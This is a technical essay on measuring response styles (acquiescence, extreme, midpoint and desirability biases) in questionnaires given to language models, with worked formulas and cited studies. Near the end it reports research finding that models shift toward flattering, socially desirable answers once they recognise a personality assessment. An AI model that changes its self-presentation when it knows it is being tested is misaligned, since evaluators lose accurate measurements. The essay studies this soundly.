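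Including the trait at a node where it isn't needed seems to do little harm. When Merhof simulated answers in which the trait or the style had no effect at a node, the larger model correctly showed no effect. But estimation becomes harder, and the items need to vary in difficulty. The repaired tree's estimate of the trait depends largely on which statements a respondent agrees with. If someone agrees with all of them, a strong trait again looks the same as a preference for end points. Measuring several traits helps, because the style should be the same across all of them.

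The repair is harder to apply to the midpoint of a five-point scale. In the partial credit example, midpoint answers fell from 40% to 8% as the trait rose from 0 to 2, and they would fall just as far if it dropped to −2. Adding αθ to the midpoint node can't produce a peak in the middle. The six-point tree avoids this problem because it settles the direction before the respondent chooses between mild and stronger answers. For five-point items, a possible solution is an ideal-point node, where the probability of a midpoint answer is highest when the trait is close to the item's position and falls on either side. Merhof has developed trees that can combine ideal-point processes with ordinary ones.

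The statistician Gerhard Tutz raises a more fundamental objection to the basic tree in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019). He calls a model ordinal in a trait if, for any two answers, the odds of the higher one increase with the trait. The partial credit model meets this condition. The basic tree doesn't, because the odds of a 5 against a 4 are *e*/(1 − *e*), which doesn't contain θ. The trait therefore has no effect on whether someone who agrees does so strongly. In the first example, the probabilities of a 5 and a 4 were 0.056 and 0.504, so the odds were 1 to 9. If the trait increases until the probability of agreement is 0.95, the two probabilities become 0.076 and 0.684, and the odds are still 1 to 9.

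The verdict depends on how strict the definition is. Tutz also gives a weaker one, which requires only that the probability of answering *r* or higher increase with the trait for every *r*. The basic tree meets this definition, since a stronger trait moves probability from disagreeing to agreeing answers. In *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, Tutz (2020) restates the complaint, saying that the basic tree wastes information by leaving the trait out of later decisions that the trait may well influence, and describes the repair as very attractive. With the trait in the extremity node, the odds of a 5 against a 4 are exp(η + αθ − β), which do increase with θ.

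### Partial credit and nominal models with style factors

Analysts can also skip the tree and add style factors directly to a model for all five answers. One such model, a constrained version of the nominal response model, is

$$P(r) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j s_r\theta_i + u_r\eta_i + v_r\gamma_i + d_{jr})}{\sum_{q=1}^{5}\exp(\alpha_j s_q\theta_i + u_q\eta_i + v_q\gamma_i + d_{jq})}.$$

The intercept *d* reflects how popular each answer to an item is. The analyst chooses the scores *s*, *u* and *v* in advance, and they define what the latent variables mean.

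| Score for answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait (*s*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extreme responding (*u*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Midpoint responding (*v*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both styles as one dimension (replaces *u* and *v*) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With only the trait scores, this is the generalized partial credit model, in which items may differ in how well they reflect the trait. Bock's original nominal model fixes no scores and estimates the order of the answers from the data. Falk and Ju (2020), in *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model*, recommend the constrained version to researchers who are used to measuring style by counting end points and midpoints, because its scores resemble those counts. Their example also shows that simple counts can mix style with the trait.

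In this model the log-odds of a 5 against a 4 are αθ + η plus a constant, which has the same form as the extremity node of the repaired tree. In a tree, however, extreme responding affects only the last decision, while in the nominal model a stronger preference for end points lowers the probability of every other answer. For the respondent at trait level 1 in the partial credit example, raising η from 0 to 2 with the trait fixed reduces midpoint answers from 26% to 10% and increases agreement among the remaining answers from 92% to 96%. In a tree, a stronger extreme response style would change neither figure.

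These differences may not matter much in practice. Meiser and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to their 477 respondents, and the trait estimates from the two kinds correlated at 0.997 and 0.993. The estimates of midpoint and extreme responding correlated at 0.958 and 0.990. But their tree had the trait in its outer nodes, and a basic tree might not have agreed so closely. In *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, Zhang and Wang (2020) compared three types of model against outside criteria. The trait factors from all three were moderately related to a criterion for content and unrelated to criteria for response style.

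### One style or two

Midpoint and extreme responding could be opposite ends of a single habit, so that a respondent who favours the end points must also avoid the middle. They could also be separate, so that someone might favour 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale and avoid 2 and 4. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles*, asked whether data can distinguish these possibilities. They simulated answers from nominal models with zero, one or two style dimensions, using 250 to 1,000 respondents and 10 or 20 items. They then fitted all three models and chose between them with AIC and BIC, which reward fit and penalize extra parameters. BIC penalizes them more heavily.

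| Model that generated the answers | AIC chose correctly | BIC chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No response style | 92% | 100% |
| One dimension | 99% | 100% |
| Two dimensions | 92–94% | 64–69% |

Accuracy for two dimensions varied widely around the averages. When the styles were weak and negatively correlated, and there were few items and respondents, BIC could miss the second dimension every time, and AIC was correct in as few as 20% of cases. Two dimensions are hardest to detect when their correlation is strongly negative, because they then look like one. Schoenmakers and colleagues suggest that 20 items and about 500 respondents are enough in most situations.

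They then analysed the answers of 28,925 Spanish students to ten items on assertiveness and ten on curiosity. A model with two style dimensions did clearly better on both indices, and the styles correlated at only −0.23. Extreme responding had the stronger effect, with an average slope of 1.7 against 0.7 for midpoint responding. Allowing for style lowered the correlation between assertiveness and curiosity from 0.26 to 0.21. Meiser and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the styles in their own data, but it too was far from −1. The evidence from people therefore favours two dimensions. It is unknown whether the same is true of language models, and a panel of 56 models would be too small to determine this by the same method.

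Schoenmakers and colleagues decided against trees for their study, partly because a 3 is in effect a refusal to take a position when the midpoint node comes first, whereas in the nominal model it is a position between 2 and 4. Tutz mentions research on whether people choose the neutral category to express a moderate view or because they are unsure about the question. If they choose it because they are unsure, splitting it off first avoids bias. Developers train many language models to stay neutral on contested subjects, so it is at least plausible that these models' midpoint answers are refusals.

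### A tree for refusing and taking a side

No published study appears to have fitted a tree that separates midpoint from extreme responding in language models' answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its two-stage model is a tree that first separates refusals from answers, then separates the answers by political side.

Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements about American economic and social politics, covering topics such as taxation, gun rights and immigration, and had eight experts and peers review them. The respondents were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, and versions of each that the researchers had fine-tuned on liberal or conservative texts. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times in its own words, giving 630 responses per statement. Another model, Mistral-Small, then classified each response as strongly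 agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree or "prefer not to answer".

At the first stage, the probability that model *i* declines statement *j* is

$$P(\text{decline}) = F\big(\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j)\big),$$

where θ is the tendency to avoid political statements and α shows how well a statement distinguishes avoidant models from others. (The printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the logistic function needs a plus, presumably a misprint.) The statement with the largest α was "The government should prioritize opportunities for economic growth over economic equality." The second stage is a generalized partial credit model for the four remaining categories, with a separate latent variable running from left to right. Wachter and colleagues report an *R*² of 0.864 for the first stage and 0.896 for the second.

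| Model | Responses classified as "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, original | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, conservative | 12.56% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated refusals in the GPT models. The two original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions on the left-right variable. Wachter and colleagues conclude that unmodified models mostly avoid political positions, and that earlier studies overstated the models' leanings by forcing them to choose.

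The first half of that conclusion is well supported for these two models, though both are far weaker than current ones, and newer models may refuse more or less often. The second half is less secure because GPT-3.5 took a side in only about 7% of its responses. In a typical pass through the questionnaire, its political score therefore rests on about eight of the 105 statements. If it declined mainly where its views were strongest, the score would look more moderate than it should.

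The classification also has no neutral category, so a response that weighs both sides and comes down in the middle must count either as a refusal or as mild support for one side. This blurs the distinction that a midpoint node is supposed to draw. The second stage has no style factor, so if a model's emphatic writing earned it more "strongly agree" labels, the partial credit model would attribute them to ideology. The 630 responses per statement come from only six systems, four of which Wachter and colleagues deliberately made different from the rest. Those built-in contrasts probably contribute a good deal to the high *R*² values.

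### Node probabilities from token probabilities

A person gives one answer to an item, so nobody can observe that person's node probabilities directly. With many language models it is possible. Before it produces an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. If the prompt makes it reply with a number immediately, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the five options and rescale them to sum to 1. Calling them *p*₁ to *p*₅, the node probabilities are

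$$m = p_3, \qquad a = \frac{p_4+p_5}{1-p_3}, \qquad e_A = \frac{p_5}{p_4+p_5}, \qquad e_D = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}.$$

The last two are the probabilities of an end point on the agreeing and disagreeing sides. Five probabilities that sum to 1 contain four independent numbers, as many as there are node probabilities, so the conversion loses no information and requires no fitted model.

The basic tree has only one extremity probability, so it implies that *e*<sub>A</sub> = *e*<sub>D</sub>, or equivalently that *p*₁*p*₄ = *p*₂*p*₅. This can be false for a single item. The table gives invented probabilities for a model's answers to one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item.

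| | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.20, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.24, 0.20, 0.35, 0.15 |
| Midpoint | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Agree | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| End point, if agreeing | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| End point, if disagreeing | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two sides differ on both items, so the extremity nodes can't be measuring style alone. Keying helps show what else they measure. On the agreeing side, a trait pushes answers toward the end point on a forward-keyed item and away from it on a reverse-keyed one, while a bias toward high numbers pushes both toward it. A tree for language models should therefore have α(*kθ* + *b*) in its extremity nodes where the human version has αθ. Half the difference between the log-odds of *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>D</sub> is then α(*kθ* + *b*), provided the item's two end points are equally attractive in themselves.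 Half the sum of these log-odds measures the extreme style.

Half the difference is 1.10 for the forward-keyed item and 0.27 for the reverse-keyed item. Adding and subtracting these, as with the raw averages in the acquiescence model, gives α*b* = 0.68 and αθ = 0.41. The same method applied to the agreement nodes gives *b* = 1.23 and θ = 0.72. Dividing α*b* by *b* and αθ by θ gives an α of a little under 0.6 in both cases, so the trait and the bias act on the choice of end points in the same proportion as on agreement. The half-sums are −1.10 and −1.12, so the extreme style is about the same on both items. With real items, differences in wording would affect these figures, so a researcher would have to average over many items of each kind.

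The sampling temperature also affects these probabilities. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves all the log-odds between answers, so an extremity probability of 0.10 becomes 0.25 without any change in the model itself. Comparisons between models therefore only make sense at a common temperature. The check on equal extremity is unaffected, because if *p*₁*p*₄ equals *p*₂*p*₅ at one temperature, it does so at every temperature above zero.

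An analyst can use such probabilities in a latent variable model by treating them as fractional answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do this for a multiple-choice benchmark in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. An ordinary item response model takes a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Theirs also accepts the probability that a language model assigned to the correct option, so the same estimation can handle language models for which only the final answers are available. Nobody seems to have applied the method to rating scales, but it would suit a tree well. Each node probability would serve as a fractional pseudo-item, weighted by the probability of reaching the node. In the first example, those weights would be 1 for the midpoint node, 0.8 for agreement, 0.56 for extremity on the agreeing side and 0.24 for extremity on the disagreeing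 side.

Takayama and Shimizu also describe when this doesn't work. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. Models that reason before answering are a harder case, because the probability of the first token after the question is not the probability of the final answer. In both cases, a researcher can ask the same question repeatedly in separate conversations and count the answers, though this adds some noise. Even reported probabilities can vary between identical queries, as others have found with GPT-4 Turbo.

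If a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the node probabilities may also drift. Merhof's dynamic trees let the influence of trait and style change with an item's position. Meiser and colleagues cite an application in which people relied more on style, relative to the trait, as a long test went on. With a language model, a dynamic tree could test whether earlier answers make the model more likely to give a habitual number later.

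### When end points are rare

Only answers away from the midpoint are used to estimate the extremity node. If a model answers 60 items and chooses the midpoint on 12, the other 48 are left for estimating its extreme style. The estimate will be imprecise if nearly all of those 48 answers, or almost none, are at the end points.

| Probability of an end point | Expected end points in 48 answers | Standard error of the style, in log-odds |
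|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.45 |

In the last row, the model has a 62% chance of giving no end points. When that happens, the data put no lower limit on η, and the reported value comes mainly from the software's assumption about how the style is distributed among respondents. Models that rarely use end points will therefore get nearly the same score as models that never do.

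Estimates of item difficulty also get worse. In the data that Meiser and colleagues used, nobody chose the lowest category on the seventh item, so they had to remove its pseudo-item for extreme disagreement, which had the same value for everyone who disagreed. This happened on one of eight items in a sample of 477 people. If 56 models each answer 1 with a probability of 0.024, as in the first example, there is a 26% chance that none of them chooses it on a given item, so about 77 items on a 300-item questionnaire would lose that pseudo-item. Most of the losses would be on the disagreeing side. The remaining data on extremity would therefore come mainly from agreement, where the style is easiest to confuse with the trait or with a preference for high numbers.

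The problem is worse at temperature zero. A model with the probabilities in the first example would answer 4 every time, so its extremity node would record only moderate answers. A model that gives 4 a probability of 0.45 and 5 a probability of 0.40 would produce the same record. Token probabilities would distinguish the two models, and so would repeated sampling at a higher temperature, but sampling would take many draws. In 100 draws from the first example, about 56 answers would reach the extremity node on the agreeing side and 24 on the disagreeing side. The difference between the two sides' extremity probabilities would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is large when both probabilities are near 0.1.

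Very small token probabilities can be hard to interpret. If a model gives answer 1 a probability of 0.0001 and answer 2 a probability of 0.001, the ratio is well defined, but at that level it may depend more on the prompt's format than on any habit of avoiding end points. Even with exact probabilities, a panel of 56 models provides only 56 values of the extreme style for estimating its variance and its correlation with the trait. That is less than a quarter of the smallest sample that Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated.

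## What separating style from trait does to the scores

Researchers usually estimate a respondent's style to get a better trait score. How much correcting for style changes that score depends mainly on how many items are reverse-keyed.

### Trait plus leftover bias

On average, a respondent with trait level θ and directional bias *b* scores θ + *b* on forward-keyed items and, after recoding, θ − *b* on reverse-keyed ones. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

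$$(1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + (1-2p)\,b.$$

The bias therefore enters the score with a weight of 1 − 2*p*. The weight is 1 when every item is forward-keyed, 0 on a balanced scale and −1 when every item is reverse-keyed.

Suppose model A has a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of +0.6, and model B has a trait level of 3.6 and a bias of −0.2.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Model A's score | Model B's score | Higher score |
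|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.4 | A |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | tie |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | B |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | B |

Each model's answer to a given item is the same in every row. The two models tie when the weight equals the difference in trait divided by the difference in bias, which here is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If their biases had differed by less than 0.4, B would have led on every version of the scale.

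A scale can provide most of the benefit without being perfectly balanced. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so the weight is 0.1 and the scores would be 3.26 and 3.58. DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, so the whole bias remains in the scores.

### The same score with different statistics

On a scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the corrected estimate *m* + ½(*R̄*<sub>f</sub> − *R̄*<sub>r</sub>) equals the ordinary recoded average. Estimating an acquiescence factor therefore cannot improve it, though software that weights items by their loadings may move the scores slightly. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* makes this point about a questionnaire in which every scale is balanced. In the same study, however, modeling the individual items required an acquiescence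 factor, which substantially improved the fit for all five traits.

The factor does change what a researcher concludes about the score, including its reliability, which is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait. The two ten-item examples from the discussion of alpha both have a noise variance of 0.40 per answer. In one group the trait variance is 0.02 and the bias variance is 0.58, and in the other they are 0.54 and 0.06.

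| | Bias dominates | Trait dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Two reverse-keyed items: alpha | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Two reverse-keyed items: reliability of the ordinary score | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Two reverse-keyed items: reliability of the corrected score | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Five reverse-keyed items: alpha | −0.74 | 0.92 |
| Five reverse-keyed items: reliability of either score | 0.33 | 0.93 |

In the bias-dominated group, alpha is far too high on the unbalanced scale and far too low on the balanced one. The balanced score has some value despite its alpha of −0.74, and its reliability would be 0.75 with 60 items instead of ten.

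Correcting for response style does not improve the score on the unbalanced scale when the trait dominates. The corrected score gives the two reverse-keyed answers as much total weight as the eight forward-keyed ones, which adds enough noise to roughly offset the benefit of reducing bias. Even the best possible weighting of the same ten answers would reach only 0.91.

Response styles also inflate reliability in human data. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* compared a 40-item rating questionnaire with a forced-choice version of the same length, in which respondents choose between statements. The rating version was more reliable, but part of that advantage was spurious, because its reliability fell once the analysis controlled for response styles.

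Correlations between scales change for a similar reason. If the same bias affects two scales with reverse-keyed shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and is independent of both traits, the covariance of their scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)\,\mathrm{var}(b).$$

Two forward-keyed scales therefore look more positively related than they are, while a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed scale look less so. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* describes overestimation for positively worded scales and underestimation for inversely worded ones. By the formula, underestimation occurs only when the two scales are keyed in opposite directions, and two entirely reverse-keyed scales would again look too positively related. The bias does not affect the covariance if at least one of the two scales is balanced.

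When two unrelated traits have equal variances and are measured by long forward-keyed scales, the spurious correlation between their scores equals the bias share. With the shares Meyer and colleagues estimated, this correlation would be 0.09 to 0.16 in people and 0.81 to 0.90 in language models. A researcher who gave a panel of models two such scales, for example on risk taking and anxiety, could easily conclude that the traits were nearly identical.

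Bias usually weakens correlations with something outside the questionnaire, such as school results, because it adds variance to the score that is unrelated to the outcome. In a study of questionnaires on pupils' social and emotional skills, *True or False* found that acquiescence weakened the predictions of scales made up only of forward-keyed items, and that balanced pairs predicted better. On a long forward-keyed scale, the true correlation is multiplied by √(1 − bias share). A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.46 to 0.48 in people and as 0.16 to 0.22 in the language models.

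Comparisons between groups depend on the average bias in each. If one developer's models have an average upward bias of 0.3 and another's have none, a forward-keyed scale puts the first group 0.3 too high. Adding more models or items does not remove this error, but using a balanced scale does.

### Why balanced keying doesn't remove stretching

Extreme responding pushes answers away from the midpoint, and midpoint responding pulls them toward it. As an approximation, let a respondent multiply the trait's distance from the midpoint by a factor *s*, which is above 1 for an extreme responder and below 1 for someone who keeps to the middle. The raw answer is then *m* + *sk*(θ − *m*) + *b*, where *m* is the midpoint and *k* the item's keying, and the expected score is

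$$m + s(\theta - m) + (1-2p)\,b.$$

Reverse keying cancels *b* because recoding changes the sign of a shift. It does not cancel *s*, because recoding leaves an answer's distance from the midpoint unchanged. For example, a respondent with a trait level of 3.6 and a stretch factor of 1.5 averages 3.9 on forward-keyed items and 2.1 on reverse-keyed ones, which recoding turns into 3.9. Another respondent with a trait level of 3.8 and a factor of 0.75 averages 3.6, and so scores lower than the first despite having the higher trait level, even on a perfectly balanced scale.

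Stretching scores away from the midpoint can't move anyone across it, and barely affects respondents close to it. When groups differ in extreme responding, the difference mostly distorts the spread of scores if the average trait level is at the midpoint, and also distorts the mean if it isn't.

Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, simulated answers to 10 or 20 four-point items for two groups with the same true trait distribution. In some conditions, the second group was one standard deviation more inclined to choose end points. When the groups differed in this way and the answers came from a nominal model with a style factor, an analysis that ignored style estimated the second group's trait variance at 2.1 to 2.4 instead of the true value of 1. The estimated mean was correct when the items were centred on the respondents, but about half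 a standard deviation too low when the items were hard to agree with. When the groups did not differ in extreme responding, the group estimates were accurate, although individual scores still contained errors.

Correcting with the wrong model left part of the error in place or reversed its sign. When Schoenmakers and colleagues fitted an item response tree, with the trait in its outer nodes, to answers generated by the nominal model, the error in the mean shrank from about −0.5 to −0.19. When they fitted the nominal model to answers generated by the tree, it overcorrected, and the error went from about −0.33 to between +0.18 and +0.20. The nominal model corrects more because, unlike the tree, it allows for extreme responding to affect whether people agree at all.

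The choice of statistical model also affected a comparison of real students. Schoenmakers and colleagues used nine items on work ethic in mathematics from the 2012 PISA survey to compare 3,389 Malaysian students with 2,863 Costa Rican students, who chose the end points of the response scale more often.

| Analysis | Malaysian mean relative to Costa Rica, in Costa Rican standard deviations | 95% interval |
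|---|---|---|
| No correction for style | −0.36 | −0.42 to −0.31 |
| Item response tree | −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.08 |
| Nominal model with a style factor | −0.03 | −0.11 to +0.06 |

Most answers were on the agreeing side of the scale, where a preference for end points raises scores, so correcting for that preference raises the Malaysians' scores relative to the other country's. The tree model fitted the data best, which is some reason to believe that a small difference remains. Schoenmakers and colleagues picked these two countries because the models disagreed about them, so the example shows that such disagreement can occur but not how often it does.

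### How much correction changes human results

Studies of individual differences within one human population are more reassuring. In *Mountain or Molehill*, Plieninger (2017) simulated answers that contained acquiescence and extreme responding, varied features such as the number of reverse-keyed items, and analysed the data as a researcher unaware of response styles would. The resulting errors in reliability, validity and scale scores were generally very small when style and trait were uncorrelated, especially for extreme responding and for acquiescence on scales with reverse-keyed items. The errors could be substantial when style and trait were correlated. Plieninger adds in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics* (2018) that they grew with the strength of that correlation.

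The correlation between trait and bias strongly affects the variance of scale scores. On a forward-keyed scale, the stable variance of the score is var(θ) + var(*b*) + 2 cov(θ, *b*), where θ is the trait and *b* is the bias. With a trait variance of 0.54 and a bias variance of 0.06, an independent bias raises the variance from 0.54 to 0.60. If trait and bias correlate at 0.5, the covariance term adds another 0.18, for a total of 0.78. At −0.5 the total is 0.42, less than the variance of the trait alone. The order of the respondents barely changes, since the score correlates with the trait at 0.94 to 0.97 in all three cases, but differences between respondents look too large or too small.

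A difference in style between groups creates the same kind of problem, because group membership then predicts style. The large errors that Schoenmakers and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the small ones that Plieninger found.

Wetzel, Böhnke and Rose (2016), in *A Simulation Study on Methods of Correcting for the Effects of Extreme Response Style*, compared how well different corrections recover the trait. A model with one dimension for the trait and one for extreme responding did best, but only slightly better than a model with the trait alone. Mixed Rasch models, which sort respondents into classes with different response habits and estimate each class separately, generally did worse than the other corrections. Extreme responding again had only a minor effect on trait estimates when it was weakly correlated or uncorrelated with the trait.

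Real personality data gave a similar result. In *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, Wetzel and Carstensen found that every model with a style dimension fitted better than a model with only the trait, and that extreme responding explained the most additional variance. Yet when they measured extreme responding with items on unrelated subjects, the trait estimates did not differ substantially from the uncorrected ones. When they measured it with the trait's own items, the estimates changed slightly, but the style dimension then reflected a habit specific to that scale.

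Adding a style dimension can improve a model's fit without changing the trait scores. It helps to predict whether someone who agrees will answer 4 or 5, and in a large sample even small gains in prediction improve the fit statistics. The trait estimate depends more on which statements a person agrees with. Stretching also has little effect on scores near the midpoint. Under the formula, someone at 3.4 who stretches by 1.2 scores 3.48.

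### When bias varies more than the trait

These findings describe people, whose bias shares were 9 to 16% in the comparison sample. In the language models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the variance of the bias was four to nine times that of the trait. If π is the bias share and noise is negligible, the part of a score's variance that comes from bias is

$$\frac{(1-2p)^2\,\pi}{(1-\pi) + (1-2p)^2\,\pi}.$$

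The table applies this to bias shares of 10%, typical of people, and 85%, typical of the models. It also gives the probability that the score puts two randomly chosen respondents in the right order, assuming trait and bias are independent and normally distributed.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score variance from bias, π = 10% | Score variance from bias, π = 85% | Pairs in the right order, π = 10% | Pairs in the right order, π = 85% |
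|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 67% | 94% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 18% | 98% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

So the reassurance does not carry over to models on scales with few reverse-keyed items. On a forward-keyed scale, a researcher who ignores bias ranks nine in ten pairs of people correctly, but fewer than two in three pairs of models. Guessing would get half right. With one reversed item in five, a human score is nearly free of bias, but a model's score is still mostly bias. On a balanced scale, the correction is unnecessary for both models and people, because the bias has zero weight whatever its variance.

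Extreme responding could be a larger problem for models than for people, even on balanced scales. Suppose that *s* has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the trait. If people average 3.7 on a trait with a standard deviation of 0.7, differences in stretching contribute about 7% of the variance in their scores. If training has given a group of models an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, differences in stretching contribute nearly 90%. The models' ranking would then mostly reflect how far each one stretches its answers toward the end points. The problem mainly concerns assistants with a strong trained character, because the models in the panel clustered near the midpoint, where stretching changes scores little. Nobody appears to have measured how much such assistants differ in *s*.

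### Corrections that make scores worse

Some researchers correct for style by regression, predicting the trait score from a measure of style and keeping the part that style does not predict. This works badly when style and trait are correlated, because the regression removes real trait differences along with the bias. If the two correlate at 0.5, it removes a quarter of the trait variance, even from a balanced score that contained no bias. This is a real risk with human respondents, since Wetzel and Carstensen found acquiescence strongly related to several personality traits. Researchers also cannot look up the right correlation and allow for it. *Different styles, different times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) reports that studies have found positive, negative and no relations between response styles and the Big Five.

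Misread items produce a different error. If a respondent reads a share *q* of the reverse-keyed items as though they were forward-keyed, the expected score is

$$\theta + (1-2p)\,b - 2pq\,(\theta - m).$$

Adding reverse-keyed items reduces the effect of bias but increases the effect of misreading, which pulls the score toward the midpoint. For example, a model might have a trait level of 4 on a five-point scale and a bias of +0.3, and misread 30% of reverse-keyed items. It would score 4.3 if every item were forward-keyed and 3.7 if half were reverse-keyed, so balancing would replace an error of +0.3 with one of −0.3. The acquiescence correction would not fix this, because it would estimate the bias at +0.6, twice its true value, and also give a score of 3.7.

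The debate over reverse-keyed items in human questionnaires is partly about this trade-off. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is probably almost never a good way to prevent response bias. *To reverse or to not reverse Likert-type items* (2020) advises against reversed items unless the researcher also uses a method of controlling bias. With such a method, the versions with and without reversed items gave equivalent results, and the reversed version also controlled acquiescence. The case for reversal is stronger for language models with a high bias share, because reversal removes a larger error. But the case also depends on how often the models misread reversed items, which a researcher would have to test separately.

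If a scale has no reverse-keyed items, a researcher might estimate the bias, *b*, on another questionnaire and subtract it. If the bias has the same variance on both instruments and correlates at *c* between them, subtraction leaves an error variance of 2(1 − *c*)var(*b*), which is larger than var(*b*) whenever *c* is below 0.5. Subtracting only *c* times the estimate would not increase the error variance, but finding *c* requires reverse-keyed items on both instruments. Judging by the results of Meyer and colleagues, *c* is probably lower between a rating scale and a behavioral task than between two rating scales.

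Small panels introduce further errors into the corrected scores. Huang's simulations in *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* (2016) showed that long tests and large samples improved the estimates of his models of extreme response style. Researchers can give language models long tests, but the number of models is limited. If score and style are unrelated, a regression correction with 56 models estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.14 in standardized units, so a model two standard deviations from the average in style would typically receive a spurious adjustment of about 0.27 standard deviations. With ten models, the adjustment would be about 0.7. Each model's corrected score also depends on which others are in the panel, so adding a new release can change the scores of models whose answers have stayed the same. The half-difference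 avoids both problems because it uses only the respondent's own answers.

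## What the corrected trait score still contains

Taking half the difference between a respondent's forward and reverse averages removes a constant shift, but it keeps any influence that depends on what the items say. Suppose a model always gives the admirable answer. It strongly agrees with "I am kind" and strongly disagrees with "I am rude", scoring 5 and 1. The bias estimate is ½(5 + 1) − 3 = 0, and the trait estimate is 3 + ½(5 − 1) = 5, the highest possible. A model that consistently behaves kindly and describes itself accurately would get the same two estimates.

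### Desirability in the response equation

Social desirability adds one term to the equation that Meyer and colleagues use for a raw answer:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + h_j\delta_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here δ is how strongly the respondent leans toward admirable answers, and *h* is how good it looks to agree with the item, from −1 for "I am rude" to +1 for "I am kind". If *h* averages *h*<sub>f</sub> over the forward-keyed items and *h*<sub>r</sub> over the reverse-keyed ones, the two estimates become, apart from noise,

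$$\hat\theta = \theta + \tfrac12(h_f - h_r)\,\delta, \qquad \hat b = b + \tfrac12(h_f + h_r)\,\delta.$$

On the kindness scale, *h*<sub>f</sub> is +1 and *h*<sub>r</sub> is −1, so all of δ is added to the trait estimate and none to the bias estimate. On a neuroticism scale the signs are reversed, so δ is subtracted from the trait estimate. Even a perfectly balanced scale therefore doesn't remove δ from the trait estimate.

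The bias estimate is free of desirability only if the reverse-keyed items are as undesirable as the forward-keyed ones are desirable. The extraversion items probably don't meet this condition. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had two language models rate statements for desirability from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. "Make friends easily" scored 8.07, but "Don't talk a lot" scored 4.98, which is almost neutral. With *h*<sub>f</sub> at +1 and *h*<sub>r</sub> at 0, half of δ would end up in the trait estimate and half in the bias estimate. Contreras found that 25 models scored 0.635 points higher on the forward-keyed extraversion items of the Big Five Inventory than on the recoded reverse-keyed ones, and attributed the gap to acquiescence, but some of it could be due to desirability.

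If models differ in δ, those differences count as trait variance. In the panel of 56 models, directional bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the stable differences, so trait and desirability together can account for only 10 to 19%. A lean shared by all the models would appear only in their average scores.

Some averages do look admirable. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against human averages of 3.55 and 3.04, differences of 1.6 and 1.1 human standard deviations. An upward directional bias would tend to raise neuroticism too, so these answers must depend on what the items say. But a general lean toward attractive answers doesn't explain why GPT-5's extraversion was about average for a person.

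The best-known early evidence is an experiment that Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues describe in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025). They gave models a 100-item personality survey one question at a time, 20 at a time or all at once. With more questions in the conversation, the answers moved toward the desirable end of each trait, starting after about five questions. Telling a model that it was taking a personality assessment produced the shift from the start. Salecha compared the shift to an average person suddenly reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion. Shuffling and paraphrasing the questions made no difference. Reverse coding reduced the shift only a little, as the algebra predicts if most of the shift followed the questions' content.

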